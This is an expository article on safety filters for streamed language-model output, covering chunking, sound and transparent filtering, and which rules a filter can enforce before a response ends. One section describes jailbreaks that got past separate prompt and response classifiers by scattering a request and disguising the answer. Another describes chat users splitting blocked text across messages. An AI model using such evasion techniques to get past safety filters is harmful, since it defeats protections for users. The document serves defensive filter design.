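# Safety checks on streamed model output: why they must read the accumulated text, and which rules can be checked before the response is finished

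## Streaming output and the checks run on it

A large language model generates its answer in small pieces, and many chat products stream the answer, showing each piece to the reader as soon as it is generated. Operators who want to keep out certain content, such as private data or instructions for violence, run a second program, called a safety filter, over the text. Streaming makes filtering harder because the filter must pass or stop the beginning of an answer before the rest has been generated.

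### Tokens, chunks and release

A language model writes its response in **tokens**, units of text that are often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) splits "tiktoken is great!" into six: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". At each step, the model uses the user's request and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a streaming filter of the same name, writes this step as $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, meaning that the token at position $t$ comes from a distribution that depends on the request $x$ and all earlier tokens. The text generated up to a given point in a response is the **prefix**, or accumulated text, and it only grows. A post on streaming from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models,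 explains that a model in which each position draws only on earlier positions never has to revise a token it has already output.

A server streams output in **chunks** of one or more tokens. In vLLM, the operator sets the number of tokens per chunk. The default of 1 sends each token immediately, while 10 saves the machine some work but makes the display less smooth. The sample chunks in OpenAI's current developer guide, *streaming responses*, hold about one token each. Those in Anthropic's *Streaming messages* range from a single exclamation mark to a whole sentence, and one reads "ello frien". A filter therefore cannot assume that a chunk contains whole words or statements.

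Sending text to the reader **releases** it, and a release cannot be undone. The events that Anthropic lists for its stream open a block of text, add to it and close it; none removes text. An application can wipe its own screen, but by then the reader may have read or copied the words, or acted on them if the reader is another program. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page on the company's filtering software, warns that violating text may briefly appear when the checks run beside the stream and not ahead of it. The same problem arose earlier in computer security. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets out a theory of monitors that supervise untrusted programs, and notes that once a program has accessed a restricted resource there is no way to "un-access" it.

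A filter meant to prevent violations, not just report them, has to check text before the reader sees it. Yu and colleagues use a buffer that collects tokens until they form a sentence. The filter then checks the response up to the end of that sentence while the model generates the next one, and the sentence is displayed only if it passes. The reader waits for the first sentence but, if the filter keeps pace, waits little after that. Without such a buffer, there is a period when unsafe text is on display but the filter has not yet judged it, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call an exposure window in *Predict, Don't React*.

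### Sound and transparent filters

A **rule** is a condition that a text can meet or break, such as "no insults" or "at most 200 words". A filter can fail by letting a violation through or by withholding or changing an acceptable text. To rule out both failures, Ligatti and colleagues require a program monitor to be sound, meaning that everything an outsider can observe obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. For streamed text, a filter is **sound** if the text the reader has received when the stream ends always meets the rule, and **transparent** if it releases every acceptable response whole and unaltered.

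Making a filter both sound and transparent is difficult, although either property is easy to achieve alone. A filter is transparent if it releases everything. One that releases nothing is sound, at least for rules that an empty text meets, and Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor of this kind can enforce any rule, though often not usefully.

Streams can also end early because the model reaches a length limit, the connection drops, or the filter cuts the text off. The reader keeps whatever has already arrived. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that can only terminate the program they watch. Such a monitor can't see future steps, and the program might stop at any moment. It must therefore forbid any partial run that breaks the policy, even if a longer run with the same beginning would have been acceptable. A text filter with a buffer has more freedom,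 because it can hold back a doubtful passage until more text arrives.

Neither soundness nor transparency limits how long a filter may wait. A filter can satisfy both by holding the entire response, checking it and delivering it in one piece, but then the output is no longer streamed. Ligatti and colleagues also describe a stricter standard, precise enforcement, under which the monitor must accept each action of a valid run before it considers the next. They think this standard is often right where any delay would change what the program does, for instance where a program needs an answer from one action before it can go on. A one-second pause doesn't change the meaning of a sentence on a screen, so designers of text filters can delay output to achieve soundness, and they disagree only about how much delay to accept.

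### What a check reads, and when

Filters differ in how much text they read for a verdict and in how often they give one.

The simplest design judges each token alone, so it can enforce little more than a blocklist of single-token words. Judging each chunk alone is only slightly better. Chen (2024), describing Guardrails AI's software in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures*, grants that such a check seems enough for profanity or personal data. It fails for politeness or truth, because whether a chunk is polite or true can depend on the surrounding text.

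A prefix check runs again after each step, on everything generated so far. As chunks A, B and C arrive, it reads A, then AB, then ABC. Chen reports that Guardrails AI built its earlier system this way and abandoned it because the repeated reading took too much time and computing. For example, a filter that rereads a 500-token response from the start at every token reads a total of 125,250 tokens, unless it stores intermediate results.

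A check on the finished response reads the text once, with its full context, but can only run after generation ends. According to Kavumba and colleagues, the operator must therefore either hold back the whole answer until the check is done or show it unchecked. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with a response, the scores arrive only after the full output is available, even if the text was streamed.

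Yu and colleagues describe the timing of checks as a schedule of positions in a response of $T$ tokens. A filter that checks at every token has the schedule $(1, 2, \dots, T)$ and needs $T$ verdicts. A filter that checks only the finished text has the schedule $(T)$ and needs one. Their filter checks at the ends of sentences and reads the request together with the response so far each time.

Researchers usually call this schedule "token-level", which can suggest that a filter judges each token in isolation, but the verdicts of the systems described here all depend on the preceding text too. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before release, and the risk score it computes at each one covers the whole response so far and takes the request into account. *FreoStream* (2026) likewise defines the verdict on a token as conditional on the request and the preceding text.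 *Kelp* (2025) describes an earlier system, the Streaming Content Monitor, as a simple classifier that takes in only the model's internal state at the newest token. The model computes that state from the preceding tokens as well, so the classifier's verdict still depends on them.

### A dose and an identity number

Take a medical assistant that answers questions from a set of reference documents. To a question about a drug it replies:

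"The usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1]"

The "[1]" is a citation to one of the documents. The operator has imposed two rules. Under Rule A, the assistant must never print a patient's nine-digit identity number. The number counts as printed if its nine digits appear consecutively, even inside a longer string of digits. Under Rule B, every dose must have a citation, which can appear any distance after the dose.

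When a prefix check runs on the reply, the text meets both rules up to and including "The usual adult dose is 400", because a bare number is not yet a dose. Once " mg" is added, the text contains a dose but no citation, so a check that applies Rule B literally to the prefix reports a violation. It keeps reporting one through the full stop, the opening bracket and the "1", until the closing bracket completes the citation and the text meets Rule B. Each verdict is correct for the text so far, but the one at " mg" is a **provisional verdict**, meaning one that later text may reverse.

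Whether a filter is sound and transparent depends on how it responds to that verdict. If it cuts the stream before releasing " mg", the reader receives "The usual adult dose is 400", which contains no uncited dose and so meets Rule B. This filter is sound here but not transparent, because it has truncated an acceptable response. It has also left a number without a unit, which is unsafe in medicine. If the filter instead releases the text in the expectation of a citation, it is unsound when the model stops after "mg." A filter that holds back " mg." until the citation is complete, and discards it if none comes, is both sound and transparent for this reply, and delays the output by only a few tokens.

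The reply never touches Rule A. Suppose, then, that the assistant had put a patient's number into it:

"For patient 412905738, the usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1]"

The nine-digit number arrives over several tokens. The code of *tiktoken 3.5.1* (docs.rs), an independent library for splitting text into tokens, groups at most three digits at a time for GPT-4-type models and Llama 3, and takes one at a time for Qwen2. Nine digits therefore need at least three tokens, or nine in Qwen2. With groups of three, the check gives the following verdicts on the prefix.

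| Text so far | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| For patient 412905 | meets | meets |
| For patient 412905738 | breaks | meets |
| For patient 412905738, the usual adult dose is 400 | breaks | meets |
| For patient 412905738, the usual adult dose is 400 mg. | breaks | breaks |
| For patient 412905738, the usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1 | breaks | breaks |
| For patient 412905738, the usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1] | breaks | meets |

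Once the model generates "738", the text contains the full nine-digit number, and nothing added later, such as an apology or citations, can change that. This makes the violation permanent, so a filter can act on it immediately. If the filter withholds "738", the reader never receives the full number, and the filter is sound for Rule A. However, the reader has already received the first six digits. An operator who wants to prevent that needs a stricter rule, or a buffer that holds digits back until it is clear how the number continues.

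Only the verdict "breaks" is final in this way. Any prefix that meets Rule A may be followed by a longer one that breaks it, so a passing verdict applies only to the text checked so far.

Enforcing a rule on a stream therefore requires knowing how much past text the check needs. Rule A needs only the eight characters before the newest token, along with the list of patients' numbers. Rule B needs a record of every dose that still lacks its citation, however far back the dose appeared. Guardrails AI now allows a different amount of text for each check. In Chen's examples, a check for personal data needs a sentence, and a check for politeness needs more because sarcasm can reverse the meaning.

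A verdict can also depend on text that has not been generated yet, and reading the whole prefix does not help with that. *FreoStream* argues that because streaming filters cannot see future tokens, they block sensitive but harmless text and become less effective against jailbreaks, which are requests built to trick a model into harmful output. Kavumba and colleagues train their filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, which may produce earlier warnings but is still a forecast. Once the text breaks Rule A, no forecast is needed, because every continuation breaks it too. For Rule B, the verdict at " mg" depends on whether a citation follows, so the filter cannot decide until the citation appears or the stream ends.

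## Why one token or one chunk is not enough to judge

Detecting the identity number required a few characters of earlier text, and detecting the uncited dose required a list of earlier doses still awaiting a citation. A filter that used as little computation as possible would read only the newest token. It could enforce only rules that a single token can break by itself, and most of the rules that operators want depend on more than one token.

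### What a filter without memory can enforce

A filter without memory treats a token the same way wherever it appears. Let $B$ be the set of tokens it blocks. The filter passes a text in full exactly when the text contains no token from $B$, so the only rule it can enforce is a list of banned tokens. The same is true of a neural network that scores each token in isolation, because its scores and threshold determine which tokens are in $B$.

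In formal language theory, the mathematical study of sets of strings, this rule belongs to a family called strictly local. Rules in this family depend only on blocks of consecutive symbols, and each block counts independently of the others (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). A finite list of forbidden blocks of $k$ symbols defines a strictly $k$-local rule (Avcu, Shibata and Heinz, *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, 2017). The filter without memory is the case $k = 1$.

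They also state a property that works as a test. Write $L$ for the set of texts that meet a strictly $k$-local rule, and let $x$ be any string of $k-1$ symbols. Then

$$u_1xv_1 \in L \ \text{ and } \ u_2xv_2 \in L \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_1xv_2 \in L.$$

When $k = 1$, the string $x$ is empty, so if we cut two acceptable texts at any point and join the beginning of one to the ending of the other, the result must also be acceptable. If a rule has even one pair of acceptable texts that can be joined this way into an unacceptable one, no filter without memory can be both sound and transparent for that rule.

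### A string that spans several tokens

Rule A, which forbids printing a patient's identity number, cannot be checked one chunk at a time. The chunk "For patient 412905" is acceptable on its own, and so is "738 people", as in "The trial enrolled 738 people." But if the second chunk directly follows the first, the text contains the identity number 412905738.

To stop that number, a filter without memory has to block at least one of the tokens "412", "905" and "738" wherever it appears. If it blocks "738", it also blocks part of the harmless sentence about the trial. The patient's number can still get through. If the model prints a stray 1 in front of it, a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left produces "141", "290", "573" and "8". The text then contains all nine digits in order but none of the three tokens, so the filter releases it. With more patients, the filter quickly blocks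 more harmless text. If it blocks the last group of every patient's number, then for a register of 5,000 random numbers it blocks about 993 of the 1,000 possible groups, and the assistant can print almost no three-digit numbers, including doses.

A check on single chunks catches the number only when one chunk contains all of it, so the same answer can pass or fail depending on where the server splits it. If a string of $k$ tokens is equally likely to start at any position in a chunk of $n$ tokens, it fits inside that chunk with probability $(n-k+1)/n$. With ten-token chunks, the check misses a three-token number 20% of the time. If the tokenizer gives every digit its own token, the number takes nine tokens and the check misses it 80% of the time.

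Checking the end of the previous chunk together with the next one works for a string of fixed length, and eight characters of overlap are enough for Rule A. It doesn't work for every pattern of variable length, such as a patient's name and a diagnosis on the same line with any number of words between them. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, a paper on exact pattern matching in streamed text, that no overlap is long enough for patterns of this kind, because the text between the first and last parts can always be longer than the overlap.

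### A limit on a total

Suppose the operator lets the assistant name a certain brand of painkiller at most twice per answer, so that answers don't read like advertising, and the brand name is a single token. If a filter without memory blocks that token, it will block an answer with one mention, which the rule allows, but if it doesn't, an answer with twenty mentions will pass. Overlapping the chunks doesn't help, because the mentions can be at opposite ends of the answer.

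Limits on overall length are even harder to enforce with a blocklist. Any word repeated 201 times breaks the rule "at most 200 words", so a blocklist that prevents every violation would have to contain every word in the language.

Avcu and colleagues describe a larger class of rules, the locally threshold testable ones, for which the verdict depends on how often each block occurs, counted up to some threshold. The brand rule is one of these, with a threshold of three, so a filter that enforces it has to store a count from 0 to 3.

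### A phrase whose meaning depends on earlier words

For rules about meaning, the earlier words can reverse the verdict on a chunk without changing a letter of it.

| What matters | Newest chunk | Harmless after | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | take a double dose. | If you miss a tablet, never | If you miss a tablet, always |
| Quotation | Antibiotics cure the flu. | The advert made this false claim: | The answer to your question is simple. |
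| Warning | Read me the code we just sent you. | Hang up if a caller says: | To continue, |

A check that reads only the newest chunk gets identical input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. It therefore either blocks sound medical advice or releases dangerous advice. Better training can't fix this. If a phrase is harmful in one of every ten uses, the check's lowest possible error rate on that phrase is 10%, which it reaches by always passing the phrase and missing every harmful use.

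The words needed to judge a chunk may also come much earlier in the response. An answer might open with "None of the following is true" and then list twenty myths. By the twentieth, that opening is several hundred tokens back, so an overlap between chunks sized to hold one sentence would not include it.

Filters that judge at every token give unstable verdicts and false alarms, which Yu and colleagues attribute to fragmented meaning. More memory would not fix this, because these filters already read the earlier text and are missing only the rest of the sentence.

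### Depending on the prefix without rereading it

In all these examples the correct verdict is a function of the whole prefix, so a change to an early word can change it. It doesn't follow that the filter has to reread the whole prefix at every step. It can instead keep a state, meaning a summary of the text so far, and update the summary as each token arrives:

$$s_t = \delta(s_{t-1}, y_t), \qquad v_t = g(s_t).$$

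The function $\delta$ computes the new state $s_t$ from the old state and the new token $y_t$, and $g$ computes the verdict $v_t$ from the new state. For the brand rule, the state is the count. For Rule A, it is the last eight characters and a flag for whether a number has already appeared. The verdict still depends on every earlier token, because each one could have changed the state.

Frost proves that, for a class of exact rules that each forbid two patterns from both appearing in a response, a monitor that stores its matching progress makes the same decisions as one that rescans all the text so far. This holds for every text and every way of cutting it into chunks, at each chunk up to and including the first block. In one example, the words "color" and "shape" may not both appear, and the text arrives as "color", "s ", "color " and "shape". No chunk contains both words, so a check on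 single chunks would pass all four. The monitor with stored progress withholds "shape", as a full rescan would. However, the monitor must not record a match too early. After the first chunk the text seems to contain the word "color", but the next chunk turns it into "colors", which doesn't count. A monitor that had already recorded "color" as found would go on to block "colors shape", which the rule allows.

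A check can save work by storing a summary of the earlier text instead of rereading it, and the verdict stays the same if the summary keeps everything relevant to the rule. The newer system that Chen describes saves work by giving each check a limited context, such as a sentence, so the verdict will be wrong whenever the deciding words lie outside that context.

The amount of state the filter needs depends on the rule. Avcu and colleagues explain that for the rules formal language theory calls regular, the resources needed for a decision do not grow with the length of the text. The brand rule is regular, but a rule that no sentence may appear twice is not, because the filter has to keep a record of every sentence so far.

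### Reading the prompt along with the response

Even a complete response can be too little to judge. Suppose the medical assistant replies, "Yes, a spoonful is fine." That answer is correct if the user asked about honey for a six-year-old, but dangerous if the child is six months old, because honey can cause botulism in infants. A filter that reads only the response cannot distinguish these cases, because the difference is in the prompt, the user's request.

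Attackers have exploited this gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system had one classifier for the prompt and a separate one for the response. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through innocuous material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. These attacks tend to make the model's answers worse. Two that combined scattering with disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

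The replacement is an **exchange classifier**, which reads the prompt $x$ and the response so far $y_{\le t}$ together and gives a single verdict $v(x, y_{\le t})$ instead of separate verdicts $v(x)$ and $v(y_{\le t})$. It starts with the prompt alone, then evaluates the response in batches of tokens as the model generates them, each time in the context of the conversation. It reuses stored intermediate results, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

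To compare the systems, Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, to look for a single strategy for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so that neither could do better by refusing more. They published the results in January 2026.

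| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model under guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find such an attack | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Share of queries refused in real use | 0.073% | 0.038% |
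| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. The rates differ by 53%, but they are based on only 15 successful attempts across both systems. If the two systems were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four.

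Besides reading different text, the systems guarded different models and used classifiers of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in guarded models matters little, because earlier tests had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The size difference is more serious. The exchange classifier is larger than the output classifier it replaced, which is why it needs more compute, and some of the improvement may come from its size.

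Later tests also suggest that exchange classifiers work better. Red-teamers tested two newer systems that read the prompt and response together. They found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against one, and 1 in 198,000 against the other, which also uses a detector that needs little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activations. The total for all three systems that read the exchange is 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for separate classifiers. The newer tests used updated classifiers, changed half of the questions and offered different rewards, so this comparison is only suggestive.

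### Violations that build up over a conversation

A user can state a harmful goal in one message and ask for help with it in later ones, so the later exchanges may not reveal the goal on their own. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a monitor that carries a state from one turn (a user's message and the model's reply) to the next, much as the filters above carry one from token to token.

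The monitor translates each turn into simple facts from a fixed list of 15, such as "the user pursues a harmful goal", "the user asks to continue" or "the reply gives procedural detail". It compares these facts with ten forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One two-turn pattern is complete when the user pursues a harmful goal in one turn and asks the assistant to continue in the next, and the assistant then gives substantive help without refusing.

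Each pattern takes very little memory. For a pattern over two turns, the monitor stores one of three states: nothing pending, an opening condition met in the previous turn, or a completed violation. Later turns cannot cancel a completed violation. To account for turns before the previous one, the monitor uses facts that record whether an earlier goal is still active. In a live conversation, it holds each reply in a buffer and releases it only if no pattern is complete. The reader therefore receives each reply all at once, and the monitor cannot take back anything that earlier turns revealed.

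Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks, against four classifiers that judged every turn separately. On the English conversations of one benchmark, SafeDialBench, the monitor caught 96.9% of the unsafe ones, while the best classifier caught 48.8%. The monitor also raised false alarms on 10.7% of the safe ones, compared with 0.9% for that classifier.

Memory of earlier turns accounts for only part of the monitor's lead. With the extracted facts unchanged, adding the six cross-turn patterns to the four single-turn ones produced 381 more correct detections over the three benchmarks and only 20 more false alarms. But the single-turn patterns alone already outscored all four classifiers on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The head-to-head test also left out any classifier that reads the whole conversation at once, which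 would be the natural comparison. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor applies its patterns exactly, but the proof starts from the extracted facts, so it doesn't cover cases where the software misreads a message.

Filters on human chat have the same difficulty, because people also spread meaning over several messages. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) recorded the public chat of four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, and extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox filters messages before displaying them and replaces blocked text with hash signs, so the recordings show where the filter blocked text and what it let through.

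The filter dealt with isolated explicit words but missed harm that emerged over several messages. In some conversations, a series of ordinary-sounding remarks led towards a child's address and a meeting in person. Kaushik and colleagues also read 12,612 messages to learn how 94 users responded when the filter repeatedly blocked them. These users most often spread the blocked content over consecutive lines, and some split a single word between two messages. A check on single messages misses this content because no one message contains all of it, just as a check on single tokens misses an identity number that spans several tokens. The researchers could only observe the filter from outside, and they infer from its output that it decides largely message by message.

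They recommend judging a window of conversation instead. Continuously monitoring every conversation could be unsustainable with millions of users, so they suggest concentrating on users whose messages the filter has often blocked. Judging is still difficult with context. They searched the data with a language model that read 50 messages at a time, and in a trial on 2,000 hand-labelled conversations it missed 29% of the unsafe ones, while only 31% of its alarms were correct.

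## Violations that no later text can undo

A filter that reads the prompt and the whole prefix can still give a verdict that the next token reverses. The medical assistant's reply broke Rule B at " mg" but satisfied it again a few characters later, whereas no later text could undo the violation of Rule A once an identity number was printed. Basic set theory is enough to distinguish the two cases and to determine what a filter can achieve if it can only cut the stream.

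### Bad prefixes and prefix-closed rules

Let $V$ be the finite set of tokens a model can generate, and $V^*$ the set of all finite texts made from them, including the empty text $\varepsilon$. A rule is a set $P \subseteq V^*$ of acceptable texts. If the acceptable texts depend on the prompt, each prompt has its own $P$, and the results below hold for each one.

Write $uw$ for the text $u$ followed by the text $w$. A prefix $u$ is a **bad prefix** if no continuation makes it acceptable:

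$$uw \notin P \quad \text{for every } w \in V^*.$$

Since $w$ may be empty, a bad prefix is itself unacceptable. Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, as Peled and Havelund note in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, so a violation is **permanent** once the text has become a bad prefix. "For patient 412905738" is a bad prefix for Rule A. A prefix that is not bad is **completable**. "The usual adult dose is 400 mg" breaks Rule B but is completable, because appending ". [1]" makes it acceptable.

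A rule is **prefix-closed** if every prefix of an acceptable text is acceptable. The simplest check on a stream asks at each step whether the prefix belongs to $P$, as if the response ended there. Every "no" from this check is final exactly when $P$ is prefix-closed:

- Suppose $P$ is prefix-closed and $u \notin P$. If some continuation $uw$ were in $P$, its prefix $u$ would be in $P$ as well. So no such continuation exists, and $u$ is a bad prefix.
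- Suppose $P$ is not prefix-closed. Then some acceptable text has an unacceptable prefix. The check answers "no" at that prefix and "yes" at the end of the text, so the "no" was only provisional.

A prefix-closed rule is also called a **monotone rule**, because once a text breaks it, adding more text cannot undo the violation.

Small changes in a rule's wording can destroy this property. Nine digits in a row violate Rule A even inside a longer string of digits. If the operator had banned only free-standing nine-digit numbers, a further "1" after "412905738" would produce a ten-digit number, which the rule allows. The violation at "738" would disappear, so the rule would no longer be monotone.

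### What a filter can enforce by cutting

Consider a filter that does one of two things with each token: it releases the token before reading the next, or it stops the stream for good. It never delays, changes or adds text. Call this a cutting filter, and assume that the model may stop after any token, so that any prefix may turn out to be the whole response. Then:

> A cutting filter that is both sound and transparent for $P$ exists if and only if $P$ is non-empty, $P$ is prefix-closed, and a program can decide whether any given text belongs to $P$.

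For the "if" half, suppose $P$ is non-empty and prefix-closed. Then $P$ contains the empty text, which is a prefix of every text. Let the filter release the token $y_t$ if $y_1 \dots y_t \in P$ and stop otherwise. The reader starts with the empty text, which is in $P$, and each release produces another text in $P$. The reader's text is therefore in $P$ when the stream ends, so the filter is sound. If the full response is in $P$, all its prefixes are too, so the filter never stops it and is transparent.

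For the "only if" half, suppose a sound and transparent cutting filter exists. The reader always ends up with an acceptable text, so $P$ is not empty. If $P$ were not prefix-closed, some acceptable text $w$ would have an unacceptable prefix $u$. When the model generates $w$, the filter must release all of it, and it releases the last token of $u$ before reading anything beyond $u$. If the model instead stops at $u$, the filter has read the same tokens and made the same decisions, so the reader is left with $u$. This contradicts soundness, so $P$ must be prefix-closed. The filter also provides the program that decides membership in $P$, since it releases a text whole exactly when the text is in $P$.

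The proof holds however capable the filter is. Even if the filter can predict very well what the model usually writes next, its input up to the end of $u$ is the same whether the model continues or stops. Random decisions don't help either, because a filter that is certain to release $w$ is certain to release $u$.

The condition on programs does exclude some rules. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* shows that there are as many prefix-closed sets of finite sequences as there are real numbers. Programs can be listed one after another, so most of these sets have no program that decides them. For example, suppose the assistant may not print any complete program that would ever display a patient's number when run. This rule is monotone, because a complete program stays in the text. A checker that runs each program would eventually find every violation, but if no number has appeared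 after an hour, one could still appear later.

A monitor that only reports violations needs only to detect them eventually. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) traces this weaker requirement to earlier work by Viswanathan and Kim. A filter that cuts off the response has a stricter requirement, because it cannot release a token until the check has passed.

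### Rules A and B under the theorem

Cutting off the end of a text cannot add an identity number to it, so if a text meets Rule A, every prefix of it does too. A simple search can check whether a text contains an identity number. A cutting filter can therefore enforce Rule A perfectly by withholding the token that would complete one.

One example rules out such a filter for Rule B. The reply "The usual adult dose is 400 mg. [1]" is acceptable, but its prefix ending in " mg" is not. Any filter that cuts replies off must therefore either leave some reader with an uncited dose or truncate some properly cited reply.

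The proof also implies that a sound cutting filter must block every dose, cited or not. Since the model might stop anywhere, every prefix of a text the filter releases must be acceptable. Under Rule B the citation comes after the dose, so any text with a dose has a prefix in which that dose is uncited. In effect, the filter enforces the stricter rule "never state a dose", which is monotone but makes the assistant useless for its purpose. Schneider notes more generally that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but forbids runs that the original allowed.

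An operator could instead cut only at bad prefixes. That filter would be transparent for any rule, but it would never cut for Rule B, because any text becomes acceptable once the model adds the missing citations.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between these two kinds of rule comes from work on computer programs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties to be proved about a program with several simultaneous processes into safety and liveness properties. A **safety property** states that something will not happen, and a **liveness property** states that something must eventually happen.

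*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that terminates repeats its last state forever, and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set, which the paper calls "irremediable". It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation inside the set. An example of a safety property is that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, and an example of a liveness property is that every request eventually receives service.

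For finite texts, a safety property is simply a prefix-closed set, which is the definition Roşu uses for finite sequences, and a liveness property is a set with no bad prefixes. Rule A is a safety property and Rule B is a liveness property. Rule B fits a pattern that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which every event of one type must eventually be followed by an event of another.

"Safety" is a technical term here and does not mean "harmless". Bans on the word "Tuesday" and on health warnings are both safety properties, but Rule B, which protects patients, is not. The term "monotone rule" avoids this confusion.

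Many rules are neither. Take Rules A and B together as a single rule. It has bad prefixes, namely all texts with a patient's number, so it is not a liveness property. It also has violations that later text can repair, so it is not a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is nevertheless the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but for finite texts the argument is short. Let

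$$S = \{\text{completable prefixes of } P\}, \qquad L = P \cup \{\text{bad prefixes of } P\}.$$

The set $S$ is prefix-closed, because if a text has an acceptable continuation, so does each of its prefixes. The set $L$ has no bad prefixes, because every text either has a continuation in $P$, and therefore in $L$, or is a bad prefix for $P$ and already in $L$. The texts in both sets are exactly those in $P$, since $S$ contains all of $P$ and none of the bad prefixes for $P$.

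When Rules A and B are combined, the safety part $S$ is Rule A, because the model can add missing citations to any number-free text without printing a number. Rule B can serve as the liveness part. A cutting filter can enforce the safety part if a program can decide whether a text violates it, so the operator needs to delay text only for the liveness part.

A single requirement can also have both a safety part and a liveness part. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker give the example of a program that must release any resource it acquires within ten steps. After eight steps without a release, the run does not satisfy the requirement but still can, whereas after eleven steps it no longer can. The safety part is that the program never takes an eleventh step while holding the resource, and the liveness part is that it eventually releases the resource.

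Operators usually have several rules. If all of them are monotone, their intersection is too, and Schneider observes that several halting monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once. If one is a liveness rule, separate checks can miss a bad prefix. Suppose an answer may have at most 200 words, a citation counts as a word, and word 200 completes an uncited dose. The answer meets the length limit and could still meet Rule B if the model added a citation, but that citation would be word 201, so no continuation meets both rules. Alpern and Schneider show that this can happen with liveness rules alone, since every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, at least when there is more than one possible state.

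### Monitors that halt a program

The "only if" half of the theorem is a version, for finite texts, of what Schneider proved about monitors that watch a program's steps and can terminate it. He derives three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it exactly:

1. Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
2. If a finite run is unacceptable, so is every extension of it.
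3. Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after finitely many steps.

Together, these conditions imply that the policy is a safety property. The second is prefix-closure, which Schneider justifies with the same argument as the proof above. The third matters only for infinite runs, so every rule about finite texts meets it.

The first condition excludes some rules that operators care about. Suppose treatment advice must not depend on the patient's ethnicity. No single response can show a violation, because the rule compares responses to different prompts. The rule is not a set of texts, so nothing in this section applies to it. Schneider's example is information flow. Whether an observer can infer a secret value from a public one depends on what the program would have done with other secrets.

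The result does not hold in the other direction, because some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting the program. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, since nothing later can undo a wait that was too long, but halting the program does not stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting works. Basin and colleagues (2012) likewise describe Schneider's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Monitors are also limited by what they can compute, and *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrects earlier work to give a better account of what these monitors can enforce.

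A filter has enough control over the output to enforce rules about text, because nothing reaches the reader unless the filter releases it. It wouldn't have enough control for a rule about timing. For example, it can't enforce "never keep the reader waiting more than five seconds" by cutting the stream.

### Violated, satisfied or undecided

A yes-or-no check on each prefix does not show whether its answer is final. Runtime verification, the study of checking programs while they run, therefore commonly uses three verdicts. Andreas Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, describes a monitor that reports a violation at a bad prefix, satisfaction at a **good prefix**, all of whose continuations meet the property, and a question mark everywhere else. For texts, the verdicts are:

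- violated, if no continuation of the prefix is in $P$;
- satisfied, if every continuation of the prefix is in $P$;
- undecided, if some continuations are in $P$ and others are not.

The empty continuation counts in each case.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example of how knowledge about a system can settle a verdict early. A system repeats one routine event until either an error or a different signal occurs, and after that only the routine event follows. The monitor checks that no error ever occurs. It is undecided during the opening routine events, reports a violation at an error, and reports satisfaction at the other signal, because no error can follow it. A filter on a language model has no such guarantee. The model could print a patient's number after any amount of harmless text, so the filter cannot report Rule A satisfied until the response ends.

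Some rules can be permanently satisfied before the response is finished. For example, if every answer must contain the sentence "Ask a pharmacist if unsure," no later text can break the rule once that sentence appears, so the filter can stop checking for it.

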